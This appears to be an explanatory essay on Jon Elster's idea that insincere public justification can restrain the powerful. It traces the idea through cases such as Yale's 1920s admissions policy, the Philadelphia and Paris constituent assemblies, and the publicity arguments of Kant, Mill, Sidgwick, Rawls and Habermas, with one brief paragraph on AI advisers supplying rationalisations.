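# The Civilizing Force of Hypocrisy: Whether Public Justification Restrains the Powerful

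## What is meant by the civilizing force of hypocrisy?

The civilizing force of hypocrisy is the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster's name for the fairer outcomes that follow when self-interested people have to argue as if they were impartial, even if they don't mean what they say. On Elster's account, people who must justify what they want with a principle can't always find a respectable one that supports exactly that, so they end up asking for somewhat less. Political theorists who study deliberation (deciding things by public argument) have discussed the idea since the 1990s, and they disagree about how often this effect occurs.

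One of the examples in Elster's (2005) *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* comes from Yale University. In Elster's account, Yale wanted fewer Jewish students in the 1920s, but a scandal had recently broken out at Harvard over quotas, and Yale's officials did not want to announce one. Instead they announced a policy of geographical diversity, which they presented as a good in itself. Its real purpose was to cut admissions from the New York area, where many Jewish applicants lived. The stated reason was dishonest, but a rule about geography has to treat everyone from the same place alike. A quota, once full, would have shut out a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee. The geographical policy could help that applicant or a Catholic from Duluth as easily as it could hurt an atheist from New York or a Protestant from Hoboken, a point Elster takes from Dan Oren's history of Jews at Yale.

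The history is more complicated than Elster's example. Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, had proposed limiting Jewish students to fifteen per cent and met wide criticism. According to Jewschool's *How to Keep Out the Jews*, a blog post that draws on Jerome Karabel's work on admissions, Lowell also tried recruiting from public schools in the West, but this did not reduce the number of Jewish students, and he and his counterparts at Yale and Princeton then turned to redefining merit. This supports Elster a little, since geographic recruiting was evidently ineffective, but it also suggests that the universities kept looking for a method that would work. A historian of admissions interviewed in Tablet's *Painful Admissions* says that Yale's Jewish quota, which the university never admitted to having, ended in 1962. If Yale ran a hidden limit alongside its public rule, the public rule restrained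 it less than Elster's account implies. The case is good evidence that fear of scandal changed what Yale said, but weaker evidence that it changed whom Yale admitted.

### Hypocrites, rationalizers and their audience

Hypocrisy here means professing a principle or motive that one does not hold or does not act on. Rationalization means finding a justification after already wanting to act, whether or not one believes it. Yale's officials did both at once, but either can occur without the other. A minister who preaches thrift and spends lavishly is a hypocrite even if he never tries to justify his spending, and many people sincerely believe reasons they found only after they wanted to act. Tocqueville, whom Elster quotes, thought that political parties act without conviction less often than their critics suppose, because they have a useful ability to form temporary convictions that suit their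 interests at the time.

Elster's textbook *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) distinguishes deception from self-deception. Interest leads a speaker to misrepresent her motives to other people, and the need for self-esteem leads her to misrepresent them to herself. The difference matters for restraint because a hypocrite knows she has something to hide and can weigh the risk of exposure, while someone who has convinced herself sees no such risk.

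Public justification means giving reasons for one's conduct to people who can judge those reasons. Publicity is the wider condition of acting or speaking where others can see and respond. A member of parliament's recorded vote is public even if the member never explains it. Publicity also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) distinguishes between facts that anyone can find out, facts that everyone knows everyone else knows, and facts that people are actively debating.

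The audience consists of people who both hear a justification and can reward or punish the speaker. In his textbook, Elster imagines a speaker who tells a public meeting, "We should do this because it is good for me." She would persuade nobody, and she would also face informal sanctions and ostracism that would make her less effective the next time. If her listeners could neither withhold agreement nor punish her, she would have no reason to avoid saying it.

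### La Rochefoucauld and Mill

The idea that pretence has its uses is much older than Elster. La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century French moralist, wrote in his *Maxims* that "hypocrisy is the homage that vice pays to virtue." The line reads as a sneer, but it also implies that hypocrisy is a sign that a standard still has some hold, since nobody would bother to feign virtue in company where virtue earned nothing. La Rochefoucauld did not say whether this homage requires the vicious to give anything up.

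John Stuart Mill thought that having to justify oneself in public restrains conduct. He argued this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) as part of a case against the secret ballot. He held that voters have a duty to vote for the public good and ought to perform it under the public's eye. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that merely having to explain oneself pushes people towards conduct "of which at least some decent account can be given". Publicity makes everyone "determine, before he acts, what he shall say if called to account", and on this account a person who finds no defence gives up the act.

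Mill thought this could happen even if the public was unwise or mostly dishonest. He argued that people who act against prevailing opinion gain most from having to defend themselves, because it obliges them to have firm ground of their own. He also thought that in some cases almost the only restraint on a majority of knaves was their "involuntary respect for the opinion of an honest minority".

Mill claimed less for openness than its admirers sometimes do. At its weakest, the check he described stops only what "can by no possibility be plausibly defended", so a bad policy with a respectable defence gets through. He also accepted the secret ballot as the smaller evil where the powerful could punish voters, because an open vote would then make voters answer to "some powerful individual" instead of the public. He believed that such coercion was declining in England. Jeremy Bentham had weighed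 the same considerations earlier and concluded that secrecy generally suits elections. The two disagreed largely about a factual question, which was whom voters had most reason to fear.

### The puzzle Elster was trying to solve

Elster came to the subject by studying how constitutions are made. The phrase appears in his 1995 chapter "Strategic Uses of Argument", which his French article translates. Most of the chapter's cases come from two assemblies, the Federal Convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791. Elster had lectured on both at Yale in 1991, so the phrase may be a few years older than the chapter. He returned to them at length in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster 2000).

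People who need to reach an agreement can argue, which means making claims that purport to be true or right, or they can bargain, which means exchanging threats and promises that need only be credible. For his analysis, Elster assumed that everyone involved is rational and cares only about personal or group interest, though he called this assumption unrealistic. Such people would seem to have no reason to talk about justice when they could bargain or call for a vote.

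He offered five reasons:

- A speaker who seems to stand on principle looks ready to lose rather than compromise, so others give way. Elster expected this mostly from people with little bargaining power.
- The language of the public interest can hide a deal between private interests, a point he took from the legal scholar Jonathan Macey.
- An impartial argument can win over neutral members who have nothing at stake, even if they know perfectly well that both sides are pursuing their own interests.
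- A social norm may punish open appeals to self-interest.
- A fair-sounding reason lets the losing side back down without humiliation.

All of these depend on somebody being sincere. Faking a motive is pointless if everyone knows nobody has it, and people who punish selfish talk must ultimately do so for unselfish reasons. Elster guessed that a few impartial people might be enough to make many others imitate them. Macey's point fits poorly in the list because it describes public-spirited language making a bad deal harder to detect. Elster's own chapter already contained the opposing view, that justifications mostly provide cover.

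Elster concluded that arguing produces fairer decisions, on average, than bargaining, even when every argument is insincere. When the powerful argue, they cannot use their full bargaining power. They need an impartial equivalent of their interest, meaning a principle that applies to everyone yet happens to favour them. The principle that serves them best will usually weaken their demand and concede something to the weak. This is a fairly modest claim, because it compares hypocrisy with the open use of power. Elster did not claim that hypocrites do as well as honest people would.

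The debate over slavery at the Philadelphia convention illustrates Elster's idea. The delegates met behind closed doors, and those from the southern states hardly tried to argue that slavery was right. They threatened to leave the Union and warned that their states might refuse to ratify a constitution that went against their interests. Elster suggests that in public they might have had to disguise these threats as principled arguments, though he doesn't say that this would have freed anyone.

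Elster did not conclude that all debates should be open. In Paris, spectators constantly interrupted the Assembly, speakers competed to be the most radical, and lists of those who had opposed radical measures circulated in the city. He judged that closed debate makes it easier to change one's mind but encourages bargaining, while open debate encourages argument but hardens positions. He described much of this as speculative.

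In his textbook, Elster defines the idea more precisely, writing that the need to disguise one's fundamental preference "may induce a shift in one's policy ...". At Yale, the fundamental preference for fewer Jewish students did not change, but the policy preference shifted from a quota to geographic criteria. Immanuel Kant and John Rawls also made publicity central to their political philosophy, but they used it to test which principles and reasons are acceptable, whereas Elster asked what happens to people who only pretend to have acceptable ones.

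### Words, deeds and beliefs

Elster's phrase combines three claims that need separate evidence: that an audience changes what people say, that what they say changes what they do, and that it also changes what they believe.

The claim about speech is the easiest to accept. In *The Market and the Forum*, a 1986 essay that contains an early form of the argument, Elster wrote that in a political debate it is "pragmatically impossible" to urge a policy just because it is good for oneself. This was one of the premises he identified behind Jürgen Habermas's theory that public discussion should lead to rational agreement, and he granted at once that it shows only that people must pay lip-service to the common good. In his later work on the two assemblies, quoted in Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, he wrote that self-interested speakers "substitute the language of impartial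 argument for the language of self-interest". They could change their language completely without changing anything else.

The claim about conduct also requires either that the available principles fit the speaker's interest imperfectly or that the speaker lose something by dropping a principle later. It does not require a change of heart. An admissions officer could stay as prejudiced as ever and still send a letter of acceptance to Milwaukee.

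The claim about belief is psychological, as Elster noted in 1986. He argued that nobody can praise the common good insincerely forever, because "one will end up having the preferences that initially one was faking". He took the idea from Pascal, who advised doubters to go through the motions of faith until faith came. One possible explanation is that people come to mean what they say merely to escape the discomfort of a mismatch, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Elster was uneasy with this explanation because he doubted that preferences formed this way are really a person's own. He preferred to say that someone who speaks with the voice of reason is also exposed to reason.

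In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, public expectations limit what representatives say, and a demand for consistency keeps them from abandoning it. They then begin to believe what they have said and, one hopes, act on it. The 1995 argument holds that self-interest alone is enough to make them act on their words. An experiment in which nobody's beliefs changed would therefore contradict the encyclopedia's account but not the 1995 argument. A parliamentary record full of appeals to the public good would not be enough to support either.

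This bears on a newer worry about artificial intelligence. Rulers, generals and heads of companies have always had lawyers, officials and speechwriters to help defend what they want to do, but these helpers sometimes balked or could think of nothing presentable. An obedient AI adviser that argues well could give a powerful person a good-sounding reason for anything within seconds, in a version for every audience. Having to justify their actions would then restrain nobody. Elster's idea offers a reply, because it does not require the reasons to be sincere, or even to be the speaker's own work. If he is right, a ruler who reads out the adviser's argument in public has still taken a position, and that position may not allow everything the ruler wanted.

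## How could an insincere justification bind the person who gives it?

A ruler who announces a principle he does not believe still leads people to expect him to follow it. Elster thought an insincere justification could therefore constrain him, because he would be penalized for choosing a principle that suits him too neatly (the imperfection constraint) or for dropping it when it stops suiting him (the consistency constraint). Elster (1997) gave the constraints these names in *Alchemies of the Mind*, having described both two years earlier in "Strategic Uses of Argument". If he is right, people act differently because they deceive others, or themselves, about their motives.

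### Finding a principle

Elster begins with a group that wants a measure, A, but would rather not demand it openly. The group asks whether any impartial argument supports A. If none does, it looks for the measure closest to A that an impartial argument supports.

Impartiality in this sense is a weak requirement. A rule may not treat people differently just because of their sex, race or occupation, and any distinction it draws must rest on a property that anyone might have. Rules based on need, merit, equal shares or lotteries all qualify. Some of the exclusions that deputies defended in Paris also qualified in form. The abbé Sieyès, one of the Assembly's leading theorists, argued that women could not vote because they lacked a universal quality, the capacity to contribute to public life. Opponents of citizenship for Jews said that Jews did not do military service.

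Impartial principles also conflict. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster quotes two delegates at Philadelphia who disagreed about what made the allocation of Senate seats fair. John Dickinson of Delaware called it unfair to leave any state without representation there, while James Madison of Virginia called any departure from proportional representation unjust. Dickinson wanted impartiality between states and Madison wanted it between persons, and each principle favoured its advocate's own state.

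It is usually easy to find a principle that suits one's interest, because there are so many to choose from. Elster wrote of wage negotiations that "the number of plausible-sounding norms is certainly well into three figures", and he thought that only an unlucky or inept group would fail to find one that justified a larger share. Tocqueville saw American politicians identify their interest first, then the people who shared it, and only then a doctrine to put at the head of the new association. If public justification required nothing more than finding a principle, it would restrain almost no one.

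### Why a perfect fit is a bad choice

Elster argues that people who appeal to a principle that fits their interest too well reveal their motive, so they should argue for somewhat less than they want. Suppose the rich want lower taxes for all of the rich and for nobody else. They could argue impartially that the benefits will eventually reach everyone, including the poor. Elster thinks this would be unwise, because listeners will notice how convenient the argument is. The rich would do better to argue for a smaller measure that cuts taxes for some of the rich and some of the less well off. A cut for the poorest alone would pass more easily still, but the rich would gain nothing from it.

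The concession is real, since the less well-off taxpayers get their tax cut whatever the rich intended. But the rich choose its size, and they will make it as small as their audience allows. Elster offers no way to estimate how small that is. An audience that cannot work out who gains from a tax bill may accept a token cut.

Elster also admits an exception to his claim that diluted demands are fairer. If the powerful deserved their advantage, diluting their demand gives them less than their due. He replies that luck and unjust exploitation usually explain inequality better than hard work, saving or risk-taking do, but says he cannot prove it.

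His other example is the right to vote, which many societies once limited to landowners. Such a rule can be defended on impartial grounds. At Philadelphia, Madison argued that strict property qualifications for the Senate would protect the people against themselves, not the rich against the people. Elster finds such arguments suspicious because they match the interest of the wealthy so closely. Literacy is only loosely tied to property, so a literacy test disguises that interest better, but it must also give the vote to poor men who can read. But Elster adds that Americans also used literacy as a pretext for keeping Black people and Catholics out of politics. The loose tie between literacy and wealth did not protect them, and a literacy test restrains the people who impose it only if officials give everyone the same test.

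A speaker has to calculate the right distance from self-interest. Some Marxists had argued that capitalists as a class benefit from a state that does not serve their immediate interest in every respect. Elster objected that nothing would lead a whole class to the right distance, whereas a single speaker can work it out. In *Alchemies of the Mind* he suggested testing whether people do this by offering them several maxims of fairness and seeing whether they chose one that served them moderately or one that served them perfectly. To test for self-deception rather than deceit, the experimenter would tell them that their choices would be anonymous.

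### Skinner on Bolingbroke

The historian Quentin Skinner separately reached a similar conclusion in a 1974 essay about Viscount Bolingbroke's opposition to Robert Walpole, who led the British government in the 1720s and 1730s. Followers of the historian Lewis Namier, who explained eighteenth-century politics by interest and patronage, had dismissed Bolingbroke's ideas as self-interested "flapdoodle". According to an article in The New York Review of Books, they had not asked why he produced one kind of flapdoodle rather than another.

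Skinner argues that someone who wants to make a questionable project look legitimate must, besides adapting moral language to suit it, adapt the project to the moral language that people around him already accept, even if he believes none of it. In Skinner's example, Bolingbroke had to attack Walpole for corruption and for relying on a standing army, because the political theory of the day identified these as the means by which absolute rulers crushed popular liberty. Other complaints would not have made organised opposition look respectable.

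Skinner's limit comes from the principles a society recognises, while Elster's comes from listeners' suspicion of a speaker who chooses a convenient one. Either limit can therefore restrain a speaker when the other is weak. Even a clever speaker may find no principle that suits him if his society respects only a few. Skinner's limit is weaker when there are hundreds to choose from, as in Elster's wage negotiations, and restraint then depends almost entirely on how suspicious the listeners are.

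The Bolingbroke case supports the claim that accepted language shapes conduct, but offers less support for Elster's further claim that outcomes become fairer. Bolingbroke never returned to office, so he never had to show whether he would govern without the patronage and troops he had denounced.

### Staying with a principle

A politician who does reach office faces the consistency constraint. In a 1998 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elster wrote that once a speaker has adopted an impartial argument because it suits him, "he will be seen as opportunistic if he deviates from it" later. He can shape the principle to his present interest, but not to interests he does not yet know he will have. Elster observes that parties with a strong presidential candidate regularly say the country needs a strong executive. Such a party will have trouble calling the same powers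 dangerous after its rival wins the presidency.

In the 1997 version, the speaker can be his own audience. People dislike seeing themselves as inconsistent, so a principle they have professed might bind them even in private.

Summaries of Elster tend to leave out a large exception in the 1995 chapter. Elster says that a speaker who wants to win over neutral members of an assembly can use impartial arguments opportunistically and inconsistently. Speakers must be consistent to deceive people about their motives, he says, but not to persuade them. On this view, a speaker could appeal to majority rule this week and to minority rights next week, as long as each argument was good enough for the case at hand.

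The other reasons Elster gives for arguing bind the speaker to very different degrees. A speaker who poses as a person of principle has to be consistent, because one visible compromise ruins the pose. Legislators who use public-spirited language to hide a private deal face no comparable constraint, as long as nobody finds out what the law really does. Neither does a winner who offers a fair-sounding reason so that the losers can give way without humiliation, because the reason has served its purpose once they give way. Elster credits the idea of sparing the losers humiliation to Stephen Bundy and sees some support for it in ultimatum experiments, where one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

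This is a problem for Elster, who expected mainly people with little bargaining power to pose as principled. If consistency is valuable to speakers because they are posing as principled, then the constraint binds the weak more tightly than the powerful. In his later, broader statement, Elster avoids this problem by assuming that audiences punish opportunism whatever the speaker's reason for arguing. Whether they do is an empirical question that reasoning about rational speakers cannot settle.

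### Why some people must mean what they say

Elster assumes that all his speakers are selfish, but they can pass for principled only if some other people really are principled and nobody can be certain which ones.

Elster based his guess that a few such people might be enough on an analogy with a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues. They proved, under rather artificial assumptions, that a small chance of meeting a committed cooperator can lead selfish players to cooperate through much of a repeated game. Elster did not know whether a similar proof was possible for impartiality, but he added that a small multiplier effect needs no proof.

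Elster did have examples of people who seemed sincere. At Philadelphia, Elbridge Gerry proposed limiting the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman appealed to family interest, replying that the delegates' own grandchildren might live in the West. George Mason argued instead that the delegates should not sacrifice "what we know to be right in itself" just because it might favour states that did not yet exist, and that new states had to enter as equals. Elster thinks that arguments for impartiality have more force for people who write constitutions than for ordinary legislators. Rival interests can check one another in a legislature, but future generations have no representatives at a constitutional convention.

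In Czechoslovakia after the fall of communism, Václav Havel and his advisers in Civil Forum drew up the law for the first elections. Majority voting would have let Civil Forum sweep the elections, but they chose proportional representation because they wanted every political tendency in parliament, including the Communists. The deputies in Paris, on Robespierre's proposal, barred themselves from the next legislature so that they would not write a constitution for their own benefit. One can doubt the motives in both cases, since a reputation for selflessness is useful to a politician, and some historians treat the Paris vote as populist one-upmanship. But both groups gave up something valuable, which makes their decisions better evidence of their motives than speeches would be.

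### Can Elster explain the norms he relies on?

The political scientist Erik Oddvar Eriksen (2009) objects in *Explicating Social Action* that Elster relies on norms but denies that they can explain what anyone does. In Elster's model, desires and beliefs cause actions, and a person who follows a norm simply because it is right is not acting rationally. Yet the hypocrite has to disguise his interest only because norms exist. Eriksen asks how private desires can have caused an outcome that only public reasons can justify.

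Eriksen also thinks that Elster misunderstands why selfish talk fails. Elster attributes the failure to a social norm that punishes such talk. In Eriksen's view, it fails because one person's wish for a bigger slice of cake gives nobody else a reason to hand theirs over. Only a reason that others can accept can win their support, so the reason itself must have some force.

A defender of Elster can accept much of this. A norm can change what a hypocrite does without motivating him, just as a law against theft can change what a thief does. The norm motivates his listeners, and he responds to how he expects them to react. Elster wrote that "self-serving appeals to the public interest are parasitic on genuine appeals", so his theory already assumes that some people act for impartial reasons.

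The objection is still right that Elster takes the listeners' sense of fairness as given. The sociologist James Coleman had argued that a norm against selfish talk would arise because it benefits everyone. Elster rejected this explanation because he did not believe self-interest could account for the norm, but his chapter does not offer a full explanation of its own. His theory predicts what a speaker will do in front of people who care about fairness, but it does not explain why they care or what would make them stop.

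Eriksen also objects to Elster's evidence about motives. In his 2007 textbook, Elster wrote that the real motive of those who wanted a literacy test for voters was prejudice or group interest. Eriksen replies that many of them probably believed that property and education made people more independent and better judges of the common good. He adds that someone who speaks from prejudice usually means what he says, so he is not arguing strategically. One cannot infer a person's motive merely because his argument suits him.

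Eriksen is right about this, and it weakens some of Elster's history. It does less harm to the imperfection constraint, which requires only that listeners make the inference, whether or not they should. But it does mean that someone who sincerely believes in a principle that happens to favour him will meet the same suspicion as a hypocrite, and may have to ask for less than he thinks is right.

### A worked illustration

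In this example, which uses invented figures, a ruler can choose between two policies. Policy A is worth 100 to him, but he has no defensible ground for it, and his audience would impose a sanction that would reduce that value by 80, leaving him with 20. Policy B is worth 70, and he can defend it under a principle, P, without any sanction. He chooses B, giving up 30 of what he wanted, although his wishes have not changed. He would choose A only if the sanction fell below 30.

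A sanction of 80 stops the ruler from choosing A, even though A would still leave him 20 ahead, because B is available. If A were his only option, he would choose it despite the sanction. An audience that wants restraint therefore needs both a penalty for the indefensible policy and a defensible alternative that the ruler finds acceptable.

A third policy, C, illustrates the imperfection constraint. It is worth 95 to the ruler, and he has a principle that fits it exactly. If listeners find the exact fit suspicious and their reaction reduces C's value to him by 30, to 65, he still prefers B. If they are more trusting and the reduction is only 10, C is still worth 85 to him, so he chooses it and concedes almost nothing.

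Suppose he chose B and defended it with P. Later, P turns out to forbid an act he had not foreseen that is worth 50 to him. Breaking P would lose him 60 if the audience noticed and cared. If the chance of that is q, his expected loss is 60q. He keeps P only if 60q is greater than 50, so q must exceed about 0.83. If q is 0.5, his expected loss is 30, and he is 20 better off breaking P.

The threshold depends on how much the ruler would lose if the audience noticed a breach. If he would lose 200, he would keep P whenever q was above one quarter. If he would lose less than 50, he would break P even if the audience was certain to notice. The result also depends on his not having foreseen the later act. If he had, he would have looked for a looser principle at the start, one that allowed both B and that act.

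### Open and closed doors

Publicity ought to raise both the sanction and q, so one might expect Elster to want every debate held in the open. He ranks the possibilities differently, with 1 as the best:

| | Arguing | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Behind closed doors | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| In public | 3 or 2 | 4 |

The ranking follows from two judgments. Elster prefers arguing to bargaining, both in public and behind closed doors, because of the civilizing force of hypocrisy. He also prefers closed doors for both arguing and bargaining, because people are less likely to commit themselves too early or to outbid one another for applause. These judgments put closed arguing first and public bargaining last, but do not settle the order of public arguing and closed bargaining.

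His standard combines fairness with efficiency, and he asks readers not to inquire how. He finds that neither bargaining nor arguing from principle is clearly more efficient. Bargainers have reason to misstate what they want, and they often cannot make their promises credible. People who argue from principle are more likely to keep their commitments, but if both sides have taken a stand on principle, both may be unable to retreat.

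The best case, arguing behind closed doors, is also hard to bring about, because an assembly's designer can close the doors but cannot make its members argue. The practical choice is therefore usually between the two cases that Elster leaves unranked.

The Philadelphia Convention shows both effects of secrecy. Madison later explained that if the delegates had committed themselves publicly at first, they would have "supposed consistency required them to maintain their ground". Because they met in secret, a delegate could drop an opinion as soon as he stopped believing it. The Convention also sometimes sat as a Committee of the Whole, which let delegates take preliminary votes without binding themselves. Elster, in a passage that Damele quotes, judged many of the resulting debates to be "remarkably free from cant".

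Madison's remark describes a drawback of the consistency constraint. The fear of looking inconsistent will make an honest delegate stick to a mistaken principle, just as it makes a hypocrite stick to a fair one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use an audience to make rulers keep their word, because the audience may not distinguish a change of mind from a betrayal.

Delegates also bargained hard in the same closed room, and not only over slavery. On 30 June 1787 Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered on 5 July that the country had to unite, and that "if persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." He went on to mention the gallows. Both sides then retreated. Bedford said he had only meant to describe what foreign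 powers might do, and Hugh Williamson of North Carolina offered a similar defence of Morris.

In Elster's terms, they had turned threats into warnings. A threat concerns what the speaker will do, while a warning concerns what will happen regardless of what he does. This too is a disguise, but Elster sees no reason to expect fairer decisions from it. Only some people can use it. A union leader can warn that he won't be able to hold back his angry members, but an employer has no similar way to present a lockout. A disguise makes power fairer only if it is a principle that gives something to the other side.

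The Assembly in Paris met in public, and Elster finds neither fine discussion nor hard bargaining in its records. The original plan was for full sessions two days a week and committee work on the others. Jean-Joseph Mounier, the leader of the moderates, valued committees because they protected members from vanity and the fear of disapproval. The radical deputy Bouche thought committees dampened revolutionary fervour. He proposed full sessions every morning and committees in the afternoon, and the Assembly agreed. Before long it held only full sessions.

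Deputies always spoke the language of the public interest, but Elster reports that many spoke and voted against their convictions because they feared reprisals. Mounier wanted a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Three radical leaders met him privately at the end of August 1789 and offered him both in return for concessions, including an end to the king's power to dissolve the Assembly. Mounier refused, saying that it was wrong to concede on a matter of principle, though later historians thought he refused because he was sure of winning. The Assembly rejected the second chamber on 10 September and gave the king only a delaying veto the next day, partly because some deputies feared for their lives.

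Those frightened deputies were hypocrites by any ordinary definition, since their audience made them profess principles they did not hold. Yet Elster does not describe the result as civilizing. His mechanism works only when the audience wants impartial reasons. If it wants a particular outcome instead, speakers will argue insincerely for that outcome.

The comparison between the two assemblies is weak evidence by itself. Elster treats the differences between them as if the institutional setting had caused them, though he admits that there were other causes. Paris also had royal troops nearby, a hungry population and a far larger assembly, so the comparison cannot show how much was due to meeting in public.

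He concluded that Philadelphia had too little publicity and Paris too much, so a constituent assembly should discuss in closed committees and then debate in public. It should also meet away from the capital, with no soldiers nearby. He thought Spain had perhaps come closest to the right balance in 1978.

Italy had used a similar mixture in 1946 and 1947, when committees drafted the constitution in private and the full assembly debated it openly. The trade union leader Giuseppe Di Vittorio complained that the private drafting shut the people out. In Damele's account, Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, had signed a motion calling for a short constitution limited to essential rules. After the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti and others attacked the motion, Fanfani partly accepted Togliatti's view that a constitution should also set out a programme, and the committee reached a compromise.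 Damele thinks this would have been very difficult in a public session. He also notes that even an insincere change of mind can help people agree.

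## Do public reasons have to be sincere?

Elster's hypocrites have to find reasons their listeners will accept. Philosophers have asked which reasons people ought to accept for the use of political power, and whether the person giving a reason has to believe it.

An invented case makes their answers easier to compare. An official proposes a law requiring every landlord to replace lead water pipes. The law is fair, and she defends it by describing what lead does to children, but she doesn't care about the children. She wants her brother's plumbing company to prosper.

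### Kant and the ruler nobody can resist

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it, its maxim, is incompatible with publicity. If revealing the principle would provoke so much opposition that the plan must fail, Kant took this as a sign that the principle threatens everyone with injustice. The test is hypothetical, so nobody has to announce the principle to apply it.

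One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state openly claimed the right to do this, other small states would unite against it and rival powers would compete for the same land. Kant judged the plan illegitimate because it depends on secrecy.

This reasoning works only if others are strong enough to resist. Kant also held that subjects may not rebel, because a state whose founders reserved the right to use force against its head would not really have a head. But the ruler, whose power is irresistible, can openly promise to execute the leaders of any revolt without frustrating his purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by this logic, a stronger despot can announce more principles and still carry them out. Kant accepted that passing the test does not make a principle just, since "no one who has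 decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans".

Kant's defenders can reply that he meant an ideal, rational public, which judges a principle instead of fighting it. Such a public could reject the despot's principle even if nobody could stop him. But then the test no longer gives the despot a reason to care whether he fails it.

The test also condemns some harmless secrets. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave, yet the raid is not unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that resistance indicates injustice only if it has some moral justification. The raid would then pass, but we would have to know which resistance is justified before applying the test.

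Whether the official passes Kant's test depends on how we word her principle. She can safely announce that landlords should replace dangerous pipes. If she announced that she supports fair laws when they enrich her brother, she might lose the vote. The first wording seems closer to what Kant intended, because he was testing principles rather than private motives, but he gave no rule for how general a principle should be.

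Kant added a less well-known, positive version of the test. He thought that principles that need publicity to succeed are in harmony with justice, because they can work only if the public trusts them. But a ruler who doesn't need the public's help never has to adopt such a principle.

### Sidgwick's secret morality

The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he argued that some acts are right only if they stay secret. He compared lying with celibacy, both of which would be disastrous if everyone practised them. A society can openly permit celibacy, because most people will want to marry anyway. If it openly permitted useful lies, the feeling against lying would fade and lies would multiply. A utilitarian may therefore sometimes tell a beneficial lie but may not recommend the practice. Sidgwick thought the opinion that secrecy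 can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

By this standard the official should say nothing about her brother if the truth would sink a law that protects thousands of children. But she makes this calculation herself. She has every reason to overrate the benefits of her silence, and the people who might correct her don't know there is anything to correct. Sidgwick relied on an enlightened few. Luban replies that it hardly follows from the wise and leaders both being few that leaders are wise. Anyone defending their secrecy would have to show that a society's way of choosing leaders picks people who know better than the public.

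### Rawls and Habermas

The political philosopher John Rawls started from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and how to live. His standard of public reason holds that people defending political power should give reasons that citizens with different worldviews could accept. *Motive Matters* (Neblo 2014) gives the example of a Catholic defending an abortion law, who should not cite the pope, whose authority other citizens have no reason to recognise, but may appeal to the value of protecting human life. Rawls called the obligation to argue this way the duty of civility. It is a moral duty, not a legal one, and he applied it mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice. Neblo thinks the same logic covers most important laws, since they also coerce people.

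Rawls's writings support this standard in three ways. People can identify with the laws they live under only if they can understand and endorse the justification for those laws. Citizens who pursue justice together on shared terms enjoy a kind of friendship. And institutions last longer if people see them as just.

Rawls also held that people may properly use political power only if they "sincerely believe" that their stated reasons are good enough and can reasonably expect that others might accept them. Yet his standard gives people a motive to be insincere. Someone who opposes abortion on religious grounds but is not permitted to cite them might use a secular argument that she finds unconvincing but hopes will persuade others.

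Neblo finds two possible answers to how sincere a person must be when she offers a public reason. Under a weak requirement, she must believe that her argument doesn't depend on any particular worldview and that a reasonable person could give it significant weight, though she need not find it decisive. Under a strong one, she must believe that she is giving the best public reasons available, and she must adopt whatever conclusion those reasons alone would lead her to. He thinks that Rawls needs the strong requirement but that most of Rawls's formulations fall short of it.

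His argument bears on restraint because there are usually more respectable reasons than policies, so ruling out some reasons may not rule out any policies. Requiring consistency does not help much either, because almost anyone can draw a distinction that reconciles their positions. In his example, a farmer opposes federal meddling in the economy but supports ethanol subsidies, including his own, saying the environment is too important to leave to markets.

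Neblo also cites Alabama's constitutional convention of 1901, where delegates openly declared that they wanted to establish white supremacy and took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes. The US Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1985. By Neblo's account, Alabama's legislators soon debated similar measures but gave only acceptable reasons, and the new rules disenfranchised more people with an even greater racial disparity. The example shows that legislators can satisfy a demand for respectable reasons without giving up the policy. It does not prove that better language made the rule harsher, because changes in policing and sentencing could also have increased disenfranchisement and the racial disparity.

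The lead-pipe official easily meets the weak requirement. Neblo would object to her politically only if her support changed the result. If enough people backed the law for reasons they believed, her greed did not affect which law the public had to live under.

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose theory of discussion Elster criticised, treated sincerity as part of communication itself. *The Trouble with Being Earnest* (Markovits 2006) explains that, on his account, every statement claims that it is true, that it is morally appropriate, and that the speaker means it. Usually only one of these claims is explicit, but a listener who accepts it implicitly accepts the other two, and can challenge any of them. The official's claims about lead are true, and it is right to protect children, but her claim to be speaking out of concern for them is false. For Habermas, her insincerity makes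 her speech strategic, meaning that it aims to get a result rather than to reach an understanding, but it gives her listeners no reason to change their minds about lead.

### Schwartzman's case for sincerity

The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman (2008) develops a more exact version of the sincerity requirement for judges. A judge's decision is backed by force, often against people who never agreed to go to court, so the judge owes them reasons. Litigants evidently want those reasons, since Ruth Bader Ginsburg reported that her appeals court in Washington had offered an immediate decision to litigants willing to forgo a written opinion, and that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years there.

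Under his principle of sincere public justification, judges must publish at least one reason they believe is sufficient to justify the decision. He adds that they may not present as their own any reason they do not believe is sufficient. They need not give every reason they have, or even their favourite one. For example, a judge on a three-member panel may sign an opinion based on an argument that all three accept, without mentioning another that he prefers.

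The legal philosopher Martin Golding had argued that none of this affects whether a decision is justified, which depends on how good the reasoning is. Schwartzman concedes that an insincere judge could give a good reason and a sincere judge a bad one. He answers that judges are more likely to find good reasons if they believe the reasons they give, and that the public cannot criticise the real grounds of a decision if the judge hides them. The first answer is somewhat weaker if other people can test the argument for themselves. The second is harder to dismiss. People who don't know about the official's brother will not ask whether the technical rules in her law suit his company.

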